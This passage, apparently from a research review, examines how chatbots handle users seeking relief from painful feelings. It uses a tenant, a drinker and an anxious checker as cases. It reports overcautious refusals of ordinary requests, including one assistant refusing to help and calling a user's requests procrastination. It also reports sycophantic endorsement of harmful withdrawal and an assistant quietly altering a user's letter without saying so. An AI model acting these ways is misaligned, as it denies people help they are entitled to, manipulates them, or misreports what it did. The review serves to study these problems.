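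These replies seem sufficient for a nurse who hands out clean needles and gains nothing from the injection. They are weaker for a company that profits from the behaviour it claims to be making safer. If the tenant pays a monthly fee for his story, the company should have to show that its limits cost it money.

### Relief with limits

A chatbot could apply harm reduction to painful feelings by giving the relief the user asks for, agreeing with them on when it will end, checking that they are safe and in touch with someone, and helping them return to whatever they are avoiding. Nobody appears to have tested these steps together. The approach also depends on the user's agreement, so a chatbot that stops the story at ten without asking has declined part of the request, even if it calls this harm reduction.

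The AI might write to the tenant, "Yes, let's find out who opened the city gates. Shall we stop at ten? And is there anyone who could check those letters for you, just for deadlines?"

Asking about deadlines reduces the harm of avoiding the letters, roughly as a clean needle reduces the harm of injecting drugs. A friend could read the letters and tell the tenant only whether he has to act by a certain date, or the tenant could photograph the pages for the chatbot to check. He would still be avoiding most of what frightens him, but he would be less likely to lose his home.

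If he says no, he still gets his chapter. At ten the chatbot could write, "That's ten, and the city will still be there tomorrow. Do you want to try one envelope, or shall I ask again on Saturday?" Naming a day gives him another chance without repeating the question every night.

The chatbot could instead refuse to start the chapter until the tenant had opened a letter. Harm reduction rules this out because it makes help conditional, but conditions can work. O'Leary and colleagues found the clearest benefit in contingency management, which rewards people for not using drugs or alcohol, typically with vouchers, and reduced use by 0.47 standard deviations. If the tenant has asked for such a rule himself, the chatbot can apply it without imposing an aim he doesn't share.

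The drinker has asked how to get through the weekend without making himself ill. The chatbot could answer, "I'll keep you company. Have you had any food and water today? Please don't drive tonight. Could you text a friend who'd check on you later?"

The friend matters because the chatbot can't tell whether a drinker who stops replying is asleep, bored or unconscious. If his messages suggest that he is seriously ill, the chatbot should drop the word game and tell him to call an ambulance. It should also ask how much he drinks on other days before telling him to stop at once, because sudden withdrawal could be dangerous if he drinks heavily most days. If he does, it should urge him to get medical advice before he stops.

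The AI could also set a limit and offer to return to the problem later by saying, "Let's play until midnight. Tomorrow, if you feel up to it, we could work out what to say to your boss." He may not feel up to it, but a weekend in which he ate, stayed at home and heard from a friend would still count as an improvement.

The mourner needs none of this, and a time limit on her trivia would only be irritating.

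### When the chatbot supplies the escape

A chatbot that helps the drinker is something like a needle exchange, because it can make his weekend safer without supplying the alcohol. The tenant's chatbot supplies the story he escapes into, so it is more like a managed alcohol programme. Unlike a chatbot, staff in those programmes can see their clients, and they offer medical care and often housing. They also admit only people with severe problems, whereas a chatbot will tell a story to almost anyone.

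The measured drink also replaces something more dangerous, such as hand sanitiser, while the tenant's story may only replace television. The case for giving him the chapter is stronger if he would otherwise spend the evening drinking, so the chatbot could ask what he'd do without it.

Limits on supply are also easy to get around. *Managed alcohol programs for Indigenous Peoples in Canada* (Campbell, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which clients drank more than twice what their programme gave them and often under-reported how much they drank. Similarly, the tenant can agree to stop at ten and then open another app.

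The tenant may also be capable of more than small improvements. Harm reduction developed partly for people whom abstinence-based services had failed to reach, and small improvements are a sensible aim when the alternative is no help at all. But the tenant might open every letter this weekend if someone sat with him. A chatbot that counted an earlier bedtime as success could record success for a year while his unopened letters piled up.

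Giving the checker relief less often isn't necessarily safer. Agreeing on three answers a night instead of twenty would save her some time, but all three would still be guesses.

It is also unclear how well harm reduction works without a person present. Collins and Clifasefi report that digital tools for drinkers have had modest effects, and that it is uncertain how long these last. They leave open whether such tools can match in-person help, and they think large language models deserve study for this purpose.

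Even the drinker's case resembles the tenant's if the chatbot becomes his usual company. He may stop texting his friends at weekends because he already has someone to talk to, and then nobody will check on him if he stops replying.

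## What happens when a chatbot goes along with avoidance?

If a chatbot becomes the drinker's usual company, he could gradually lose his friends. Trials have begun to find small effects of this kind, on loneliness and on how much people enjoy the company they have. Researchers know much less about avoidance. In simulated conversations, chatbots sometimes support it readily. Clinicians have a plausible theory of how endless reassurance could keep a fear going, but nobody has yet tested it on users.

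### How often chatbots go along

For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, the companion app Replika and several apps sold as therapy. Each teenager asked each chatbot to support two bad ideas. By Clark's count, the chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, though the published breakdown by idea adds up to 20.

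The idea the chatbots supported most came from a 15-year-old girl with depression who had stopped going to school, taking her medication and talking to her friends and family. She wanted to spend the next month in her bedroom, talking only to her AI friends. Nine of the ten chatbots endorsed the plan. They called it "mature" or "bold", and some offered to draft a letter to persuade her parents. The chatbots were apparently much less prepared for withdrawal, which can look like rest, than for drugs and weapons. None endorsed another teenager's plan to try cocaine, and only one endorsed taking a knife to school.

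Clark made it fairly hard for the chatbots to refuse. He pressed each one for a clear answer and praised it for being supportive. The girl also said that her urges to harm herself eased when she was alone, which made a month in her room sound more reasonable than it was. Clark tested each idea only once on each chatbot, so nine out of ten is a rough figure.

A much larger test gave a more favourable result for the kind of request the checker makes. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting reassurance that lets them avoid something. Nine chatbots each talked to every user three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A second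 model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores rose as the conversations went on. They were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for users with OCD. Among the six aims, they were lowest for users who wanted reassurance or short-term relief. The team also simulated healthy adults with the same aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were less concerning than their replies to vulnerable users. This fits the view that an evening of trivia is unlikely to do the mourner much harm.

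The checker's case is less clear, because no conversation lasted more than ten exchanges and half ended within eight, while she is on her twentieth question and may start again tomorrow. The scores also rate only the replies, and no real users took part who could have been helped or harmed. The clinicians who checked a sample of the scores agreed only modestly with one another (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a clinician and the model). When a reply to a user with OCD caused concern, the problem tended to be dependence, avoidance or reassurance.

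The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and done the scoring, the team retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Where the team tested an older and a newer model from the same developer, the newer one generally caused less concern, except at xAI. All nine chatbots now have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

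Weilnhammer and colleagues also report a finding that may hold for longer. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue, later replies were less concerning for at least five more exchanges, by about 0.4 points on average. So a chatbot's first response when the tenant mentions his letters may affect much of what follows that evening.

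A single reply can also go along with a user in several ways. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing. Suppose the tenant writes that his landlord is out to get him and he can't face the letters. Saying that anyone would dread them is soothing. Pointing out that a letter might only announce an inspection is reframing. Agreeing that the landlord is persecuting him is endorsing, and it gives him a reason to leave the letters unopened.

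The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Each soothing behaviour they looked for appeared in at least 80% of the replies, and each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19 to 40%. The model answered every post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. Both roles made it more soothing, but it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and endorsed less and reframed more as a therapist. The shifts were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation for endorsing and reframing.

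Endorsement is sometimes right, since some landlords do treat tenants unfairly. But the chatbot has heard only one side, and it is more likely to tell a user he is right if he has asked it to be his friend. People who were venting also got more endorsement than people who asked for advice.

### How reassurance could keep a fear going

People with OCD have recurring, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. In 2026 the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude and his colleague Ashley Golden published a model of how general-purpose chatbots can keep OCD and anxiety disorders going. Aboujaoude explained the reasoning in a podcast interview with Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*

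Each time the chatbot tells the checker that the stove is almost certainly off, she feels better within seconds, and as with other avoidance, the relief makes her more likely to ask again. According to Aboujaoude, when the doubt returns, only the same immediate reassurance will calm the person. So she asks sooner and gets less practice at calming herself.

A partner would eventually break this pattern. In Aboujaoude's example, which also involves a stove, the partner stops answering after three or four questions and both people feel awkward. That is unpleasant for the checker, but it leaves her alone with the doubt long enough to learn that it fades. A chatbot answers the twentieth question as readily as the first. It also tends to agree with users and to write confidently, even about a kitchen it can't see.

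Aboujaoude thinks the same thing happens with perfectionism. One of his patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he had to find the best route, connection and price. With a chatbot, which could always suggest another improvement, planning took him 10 to 12 hours. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots create new anxiety disorders in people who had only mild tendencies, a stronger claim that he is still researching.

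Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, describe the learning that reassurance might prevent. The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what triggers their fears while holding back from their compulsions. The checker would cook dinner, leave the kitchen and go to bed without checking the stove or asking anyone about it. She expects a fire, but in the morning the house is still there. On the current theory, she learns from the difference between what she expected and what happened, provided she bears the uncertainty until then. If a chatbot tells her at midnight that the stove is off, her uncertainty ends early, and she learns less from finding the house intact in the morning.

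Chatbots might interfere with this learning. They can sound more certain than a relative would, and the checker can reword her question until the answer fits her exact doubt, for instance that the knob was halfway between off and low. A chatbot that tends to agree may also accept her fear and list the ways an unattended stove can start a fire. It can also replace a relative who answers the same question every night. A relative may get tired of answering or agree to help with the treatment, but a chatbot doesn't reliably detect that its answers have become part of the disorder.

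Zaboski and colleagues don't think a source that never answers would be ideal either. They expect the harm to vary by product, and a chatbot that hedges should do less of it because it gives less certainty. If so, replying that it has no way of knowing about the stove may be better for the checker as well as more honest.

Some people with OCD describe their own use of chatbots in much the same way. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examined 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions that involved AI. The posters asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed things to them, or had them make decisions. Many knew that this was a compulsion and wanted to stop. One had begun asking ChatGPT instead of friends, and thought the friends now believed the OCD had improved. People who might have noticed the problem no longer hear the questions, a drawback that Aboujaoude's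 model would predict.

Other posts described different experiences. One writer said that reassurance from AI always helped end a spiral of worry, another that ChatGPT had refused to answer any more reassurance questions, and a third that AI had encouraged compulsions. Barkhuff found the posts by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and was the only person to classify them, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are.

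Armstrong's (2026) case report, *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. In 2024, her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over two years, she came to use it for about 90% of her work emails, to interpret messages from men she was dating, and to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. She used it several times a day at uncertain times, such as after a breakup, but could go for days without it when life was calmer.

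Hailey knew chatbots tend to flatter. She told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers, then asked whether it was just saying what she wanted to hear. Its predictions about graduate school made her more distressed, but she struggled to stop asking for them. She had once written essays easily but now stared at an empty screen. When her therapist asked, she decided she had lost confidence rather than ability. She still chose presents and planned birthdays without help because she trusted her own judgement in those matters.

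This is all theory and observation. Hailey was already anxious and had long asked other people for reassurance, so her confidence might have fallen anyway, and Armstrong doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused it. Zaboski and colleagues point out that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure. They suggest testing this by varying how quickly and how confidently an answer arrives while keeping its source the same. They also say that if the amount of time patients spend with AI predicts their progress better than what they use it for, much of the case for looking at reassurance would fail.

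### What happens to people who use chatbots

Outcome studies have mostly measured loneliness and dependence. In the best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

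But participants chose how long they talked, and someone having a lonely month may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks. The researchers did randomly assign the format (text or one of two voices) and the kind of conversation. People assigned personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier, but also less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about whatever they liked. The personal subjects were questions such as what they felt grateful for, which is quite different from asking for help to forget a pile of letters.

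In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to lose access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

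These effects are small, and the experiment had weaknesses. People who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for those who gave it up for one day, and more of them finished the study (86% against 74%). The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. Participants also knew what they had given up, which may have influenced how they described their social lives.

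About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through a work problem with colleagues. So a chatbot may reduce human contact just by being useful. For example, the tenant might ask a chatbot what "notice to quit" means instead of phoning his sister, who would probably have asked why he wanted to know.

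The most relevant trial is a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers think that when an AI makes people feel understood without effort, those people hold their friends to a higher standard.

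In a separate experiment, the team asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with an affirming or a neutral AI and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the affirming AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Someone who feels that way about a pile of unopened letters may never mention it to anyone who could help, though the experiment measured only what people expected.

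The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 people twice, links heavier use to lower wellbeing, partly through less in-person contact. But lonely people may turn to these chatbots because they already have little contact. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* offers some support for that order of events, citing a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

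None of these findings is about avoidance. In a study of hours or loneliness, an evening of role-play counts the same whether the tenant has dealt with his post or hidden it in a drawer. To learn how the chatbot's going along affects him, researchers would have to find people who are putting off a task, vary what the chatbot does, and later check whether the task got done. For the checker, they could record how long she waits before asking again and whether the wait gets shorter from week to week.

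### Is it an addiction?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that some people are addicted to chatbots. They identified three patterns in 334 Reddit posts and comments. One of them, "escapist roleplay", closely resembles the tenant's evenings. Users described relapses and said their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives. The "genie" in the title refers to how chatbots give people exactly what they want for very little effort. But the team searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so most of these users probably already thought of their chatbot use as an addiction.

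Critics reply that there is too little evidence of people suffering serious consequences or becoming unable to function. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis and that some researchers have adapted their criteria from gaming and social media. Such criteria can be too broad. For example, Shen and colleagues take six components of addiction from earlier work, and one of them is using an activity to change one's mood. The mourner does that with her trivia, as does anyone who asks for relief from a feeling.

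A randomised trial reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also gives some reason for doubt. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People assigned to a companion may not get as attached as people who seek one out, so the trial doesn't rule out addiction in a minority.

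Even if the tenant could give up the role-play tomorrow without missing it, he would still have a problem, because he has left his letters unread for three months. Calling him an addict might even mislead a designer into concluding that he needs less role-play, when what matters is whether he opens his post.

### Why users' ratings can't settle it

Users like these replies, which is part of the difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for potential "disempowerment", meaning exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They found the potential for severe disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand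 for each kind, but it was more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Yet some people who sent personal messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

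A thumbs-up records how someone felt when the reply arrived. A user who keeps checking with a chatbot late at night could feel relief at each of twenty answers and approve of them all, yet still wish in the morning that she had gone to bed. Such ratings also feed back into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies during training. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

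This evidence is also limited, because Anthropic's tool mostly identified conversations that might disempower someone, without showing that they had. The people who expressed regret weren't necessarily the ones who had clicked thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may have a settled wish to let an AI decide for them, in which case their approval would be sincere and lasting.

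Outsiders who rate replies do little better. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to read three versions of the replies, written with no special instructions, as a friend, and as a therapist, and to look for each kind of support. By majority vote, the participants identified only 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the three versions about equally helpful, although the friend version contained more endorsement and the therapist version more reframing. Thirty is a small number, and the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. But the participants were calm, were reading about someone else's troubles, and had been told to look for endorsement, advantages that a distressed user doesn't have.

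People may prefer an affirming reply even when they can compare it with others. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without saying which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Both are sensible reasons to like a chatbot, but they can't be distinguished in a single satisfaction score.

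Asking users again some weeks later would help, since the checker would then know how her nights had gone. But what users say later depends partly on luck. The tenant may remember the role-play fondly if his letters turn out to be about a boiler inspection. If he is evicted, he may blame the chatbot for ninety evenings, even though he would have spent them watching television without it.

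## What happens when a chatbot redirects or refuses?

A chatbot can also do harm by declining a request. People who have confided in a chatbot sometimes experience a refusal as rejection, and some take the same request to another product. Nobody knows how common these reactions are, and there is even less evidence on whether a refusal helps people face what they were avoiding. The wording of a refusal clearly affects how much people like it, but they may not be helped by the wording they like best.

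### After the user says no

Suppose a chatbot suggests that the tenant ask a friend to look at his letters, and he replies that he'd rather have the story. Most safety tests stop before the user declines a suggestion. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what chatbots do next, using a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts. The study included 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements, ranging from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day.

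When a chatbot recommended outside help, the script declined it, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Outside help could be a crisis line, a doctor, a friend or being near someone. The script kept declining, up to ten times, until a reply contained no such recommendation. It then changed the subject to medieval history to test whether the chatbot would return to the earlier subject.

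Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. For each of the five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner, although the older Claude models had also stopped almost at once.

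The table shows five of the chatbots. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of replies during the refusals.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended it again after the change of subject | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
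| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% | 0% |

The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but in only 2.0% of these did they ask about obstacles to getting it. A motivational interviewer would probably begin with that question. The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated the referral, while those that dropped it sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). For example, when one user first refused, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it also asked whether the user was safe.

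A chatbot with a low persistence score may still return to the referral later. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, but in three quarters of its conversations it brought up outside help again after the subject had changed. Chatbots also returned to the referral more often when users expressed greater danger. They did so in 68% of conversations that opened with an intention to die, compared with 40% of those that opened with a passive wish to be dead.

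Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but repetition can also fail. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, describes a respondent whose chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. The respondent got frustrated, didn't call, and went to sleep.

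No real users took part in the 2,550 conversations, so the study can't show whether anyone would have sought help or felt abandoned. The simulated user had no history and never explained or softened a refusal. In its second refusal, it called the chatbot the only one it could talk to, which practically invites an offer of support. However, the link between stopping early and offering support also held for replies to the first refusal alone.

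Applying the results to ordinary requests for relief requires even more care. Companies prepare their chatbots for disclosures of suicidal thoughts, and California now requires companion chatbots to respond with a referral. All 17 chatbots gave one, so we can't infer much from that about whether any of them would mention the tenant's letters. Persistence also matters less in the tenant's case, because his problem can wait until tomorrow.

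One result that probably does carry over is that a chatbot's first reply is a poor predictor of its second. To learn how a chatbot handles avoidance, developers should test how it responds after the user dismisses its suggestion. The drinker might well decline to text a friend, and if the chatbot then offers to be his support for the weekend, it makes it easier for him not to contact the friend.

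### When a refusal feels like rejection

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm someone who has confided in a chatbot. The paper describes a person who shares something painful, finds the chatbot receptive and comes to feel safe with it. Then one message triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot switches from sympathetic replies to a stock statement that it can't continue. The person may decide that they said something shameful, or that even a machine won't listen, and become less willing to seek help anywhere. Because signs of severe distress trigger the rule, the refusal tends to come when the person most needs support.

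Ni and Yang support this with attachment theory, which concerns people's bonds with those they rely on for safety, and with the ethics of psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. The comparison with therapy is imperfect because a therapist has professional duties and goals agreed with the client. Ni and Yang acknowledge this and present their work as a conceptual framework that still needs testing. Their only example is an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote.

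They also propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits before anything sensitive came up. When it reached one, it would acknowledge the feeling, explain the rule in plain words, offer two to four choices, and say that the limit reflects its design and not the user's behaviour. Most of this sounds sensible, though it is just as untested. One of their sample replies includes the phrase "what's safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot has something at stake too and could strengthen the kind of attachment that makes refusals hurt.

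The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had met a refusal. In the interviews, users described shame, betrayal and losing a friend. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than several did when he was young, and it told him to see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. If the drinker reacted the same way, he might keep drinking and stop mentioning it.

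Another user switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss her religious practices. One man was angry at first but came to think that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He attributed this change of mind partly to living ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

Survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. On average, they rated the short-term effect 3.49, or mildly harmful, and the long-term effect 4.07, or roughly neutral. These ratings were mostly guesses about other people's cases, which the researchers took from news stories and Reddit posts that leaned towards bad experiences. The study shows how a refusal can feel, but not how common that reaction is.

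### Pushing back

Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. According to research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), people who face an open restriction imposed from outside may resist it, look for a way around it or rally others against it. If a chatbot tells the drinker to stop, he may open another bottle partly to show that the decision is his.

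Experiments on reactance to chatbots tend to use calmer situations. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants imagined planning something unwise, such as ordering a very salty meal, and a chatbot then commented in one of several styles. Someone imagining a salty meal has much less to defend than a tenant who dreads an evening without his story.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people work with a scripted assistant on a letter in favour of an investment. In the scenario, a major backer then pulled out, and the participants decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88% of participants sent it. The share was 60% when the assistant openly resisted, 61% when it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view, and 47% when it reopened the decision by citing the participant's own earlier reason.

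Participants could get the letter by repeating the instruction, so reactance might have led them to insist, but many let the matter drop. Investing imaginary money is very different from escaping dread, but the result suggests that even a polite question can change what people do. Such a question could help the tenant if it comes before the story, but it could hurt him if he has finally asked for help writing to his landlord and the chatbot asks about his feelings first.

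In another version, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Three quarters of participants sent it. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that obeyed, yet 11 of the 45 who sent the letter said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People can't object to a change they don't notice, as with the tenant's secretly dulled story.

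Yang also collected public reports of situations like the tenant's and the checker's. One assistant listed the images a user had tried to make that day, called the latest request procrastination and refused to help. Other assistants treated repeated questions as anxious avoidance. By contrast, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code, later asked for some anyway, and was delighted when it refused. People choose which stories to post, so these reports can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. But the programmer had set the rule in advance, as the tenant did when he asked the chatbot to hold back his story until he had opened a letter.

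A referral to another person may also disappoint someone who chose a machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people said whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, and researchers gave some of them the other one. AI support had an advantage only for people who had chosen it. But the human partners were not friends who knew them, so the result is weak evidence against suggesting that the drinker text someone he trusts.

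### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users' reactions to losing GPT-4o give some idea of the drawbacks of a colder manner. OpenAI released this model in 2024, and many users found it unusually warm. The company withdrew it in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that GPT-4o's defenders found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. They partly blamed new safeguards, which checked for signs of health problems and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. Some set up their own versions through OpenAI's service for developers, which still offered the model.

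For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the time the model was retired in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 31% mentioned its conversational style. Of all posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. This doesn't show that few people left, because someone happy with another chatbot has little reason to post under that hashtag.

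These posts are evidence of strong feeling in a small group. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, and people who didn't mind losing it had no reason to protest. The posts also mix several complaints together. Users might have missed a familiar model, a warm tone or the absence of safeguards, or resented having no say. Lai examined 1,482 posts about the first removal, in August 2025, and linked the loss of choice to protests about users' rights. Some of that anger would probably have arisen even if the replacement had been just as warm.

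The newer models may not have been less empathetic. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations. All three scored between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy, with no significant difference. The later models were better at recognising a crisis but more prone to giving advice best left to professionals. However, the researchers used a language model to do the scoring, on a platform run by their own company, and they tested GPT-5-mini, not the GPT-5.2 that users were complaining about. Users may also have been describing a change in tone that the scores didn't capture.

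A randomised trial gives a better estimate of how a chatbot's coldness affects people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Participants found both about equally helpful throughout, and the conversations brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

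So a cooler manner may make a developer's chatbot less appealing at first without harming users much. But these participants started with a cold chatbot, whereas GPT-4o's users lost a warm one. The tenant would be in the same position as GPT-4o's users if his chatbot turned formal after playing along for ninety nights. A chatbot can also turn him down kindly, so a refusal doesn't require a cooler manner.

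### Comparing ways to decline

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to play users with good or bad motives and rate full answers and several kinds of refusal. One request was for classic jokes, which someone might want to use to offend people. Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. They rated refusals that gave a reason or suggested a related topic somewhat higher than bare ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people also found brief denials more frustrating than replies that offered information or another direction.

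The refusal people liked best in Zheng and colleagues' study was what they call partial compliance, which lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. But these replies were deliberately vague, with no acknowledgement that anything was left out. That makes them quite different from openly giving the tenant half a chapter, and closer to the altered letter in Yang's experiment. The requests were also single messages without emotional content.

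| Way of declining | What the tenant might read | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't continue this story." | People like it least |
| Refusal with a reason | "I don't want to help you put those letters off again tonight." | People like it somewhat better and find it more open |
| Question | "Before we start, shall we look at one letter?" | Yang's results suggest it can change what people do, for better or worse |
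| Partial help | "I'll tell a short chapter, and then let's open one envelope." | People like partial help best, but Zheng and colleagues tested only a disguised form |
| Offer to return later | "Here's the chapter. Can I ask about the letters on Saturday?" | Some chatbots return to a subject unprompted, but its effect on users is unknown |

The ratings measure what people like, which may have little to do with whether the tenant opens his post. Still, a chatbot that declines should probably say so and explain why. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred blunt refusals to soft changes of subject because she could tell what was happening. She also liked a message from the companion app Replika saying that it was still learning how to discuss a topic. That message avoids blaming the user, but it would be untrue from a chatbot that has told the tenant ninety chapters and could easily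 tell another.

Partial help and an offer to return later look most promising for the tenant, because he keeps some relief and the letters stay under discussion. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because there seems to be no randomised trial yet that compares ways of declining among people who use a chatbot to put off a real task. The evidence on going along has the same gap.

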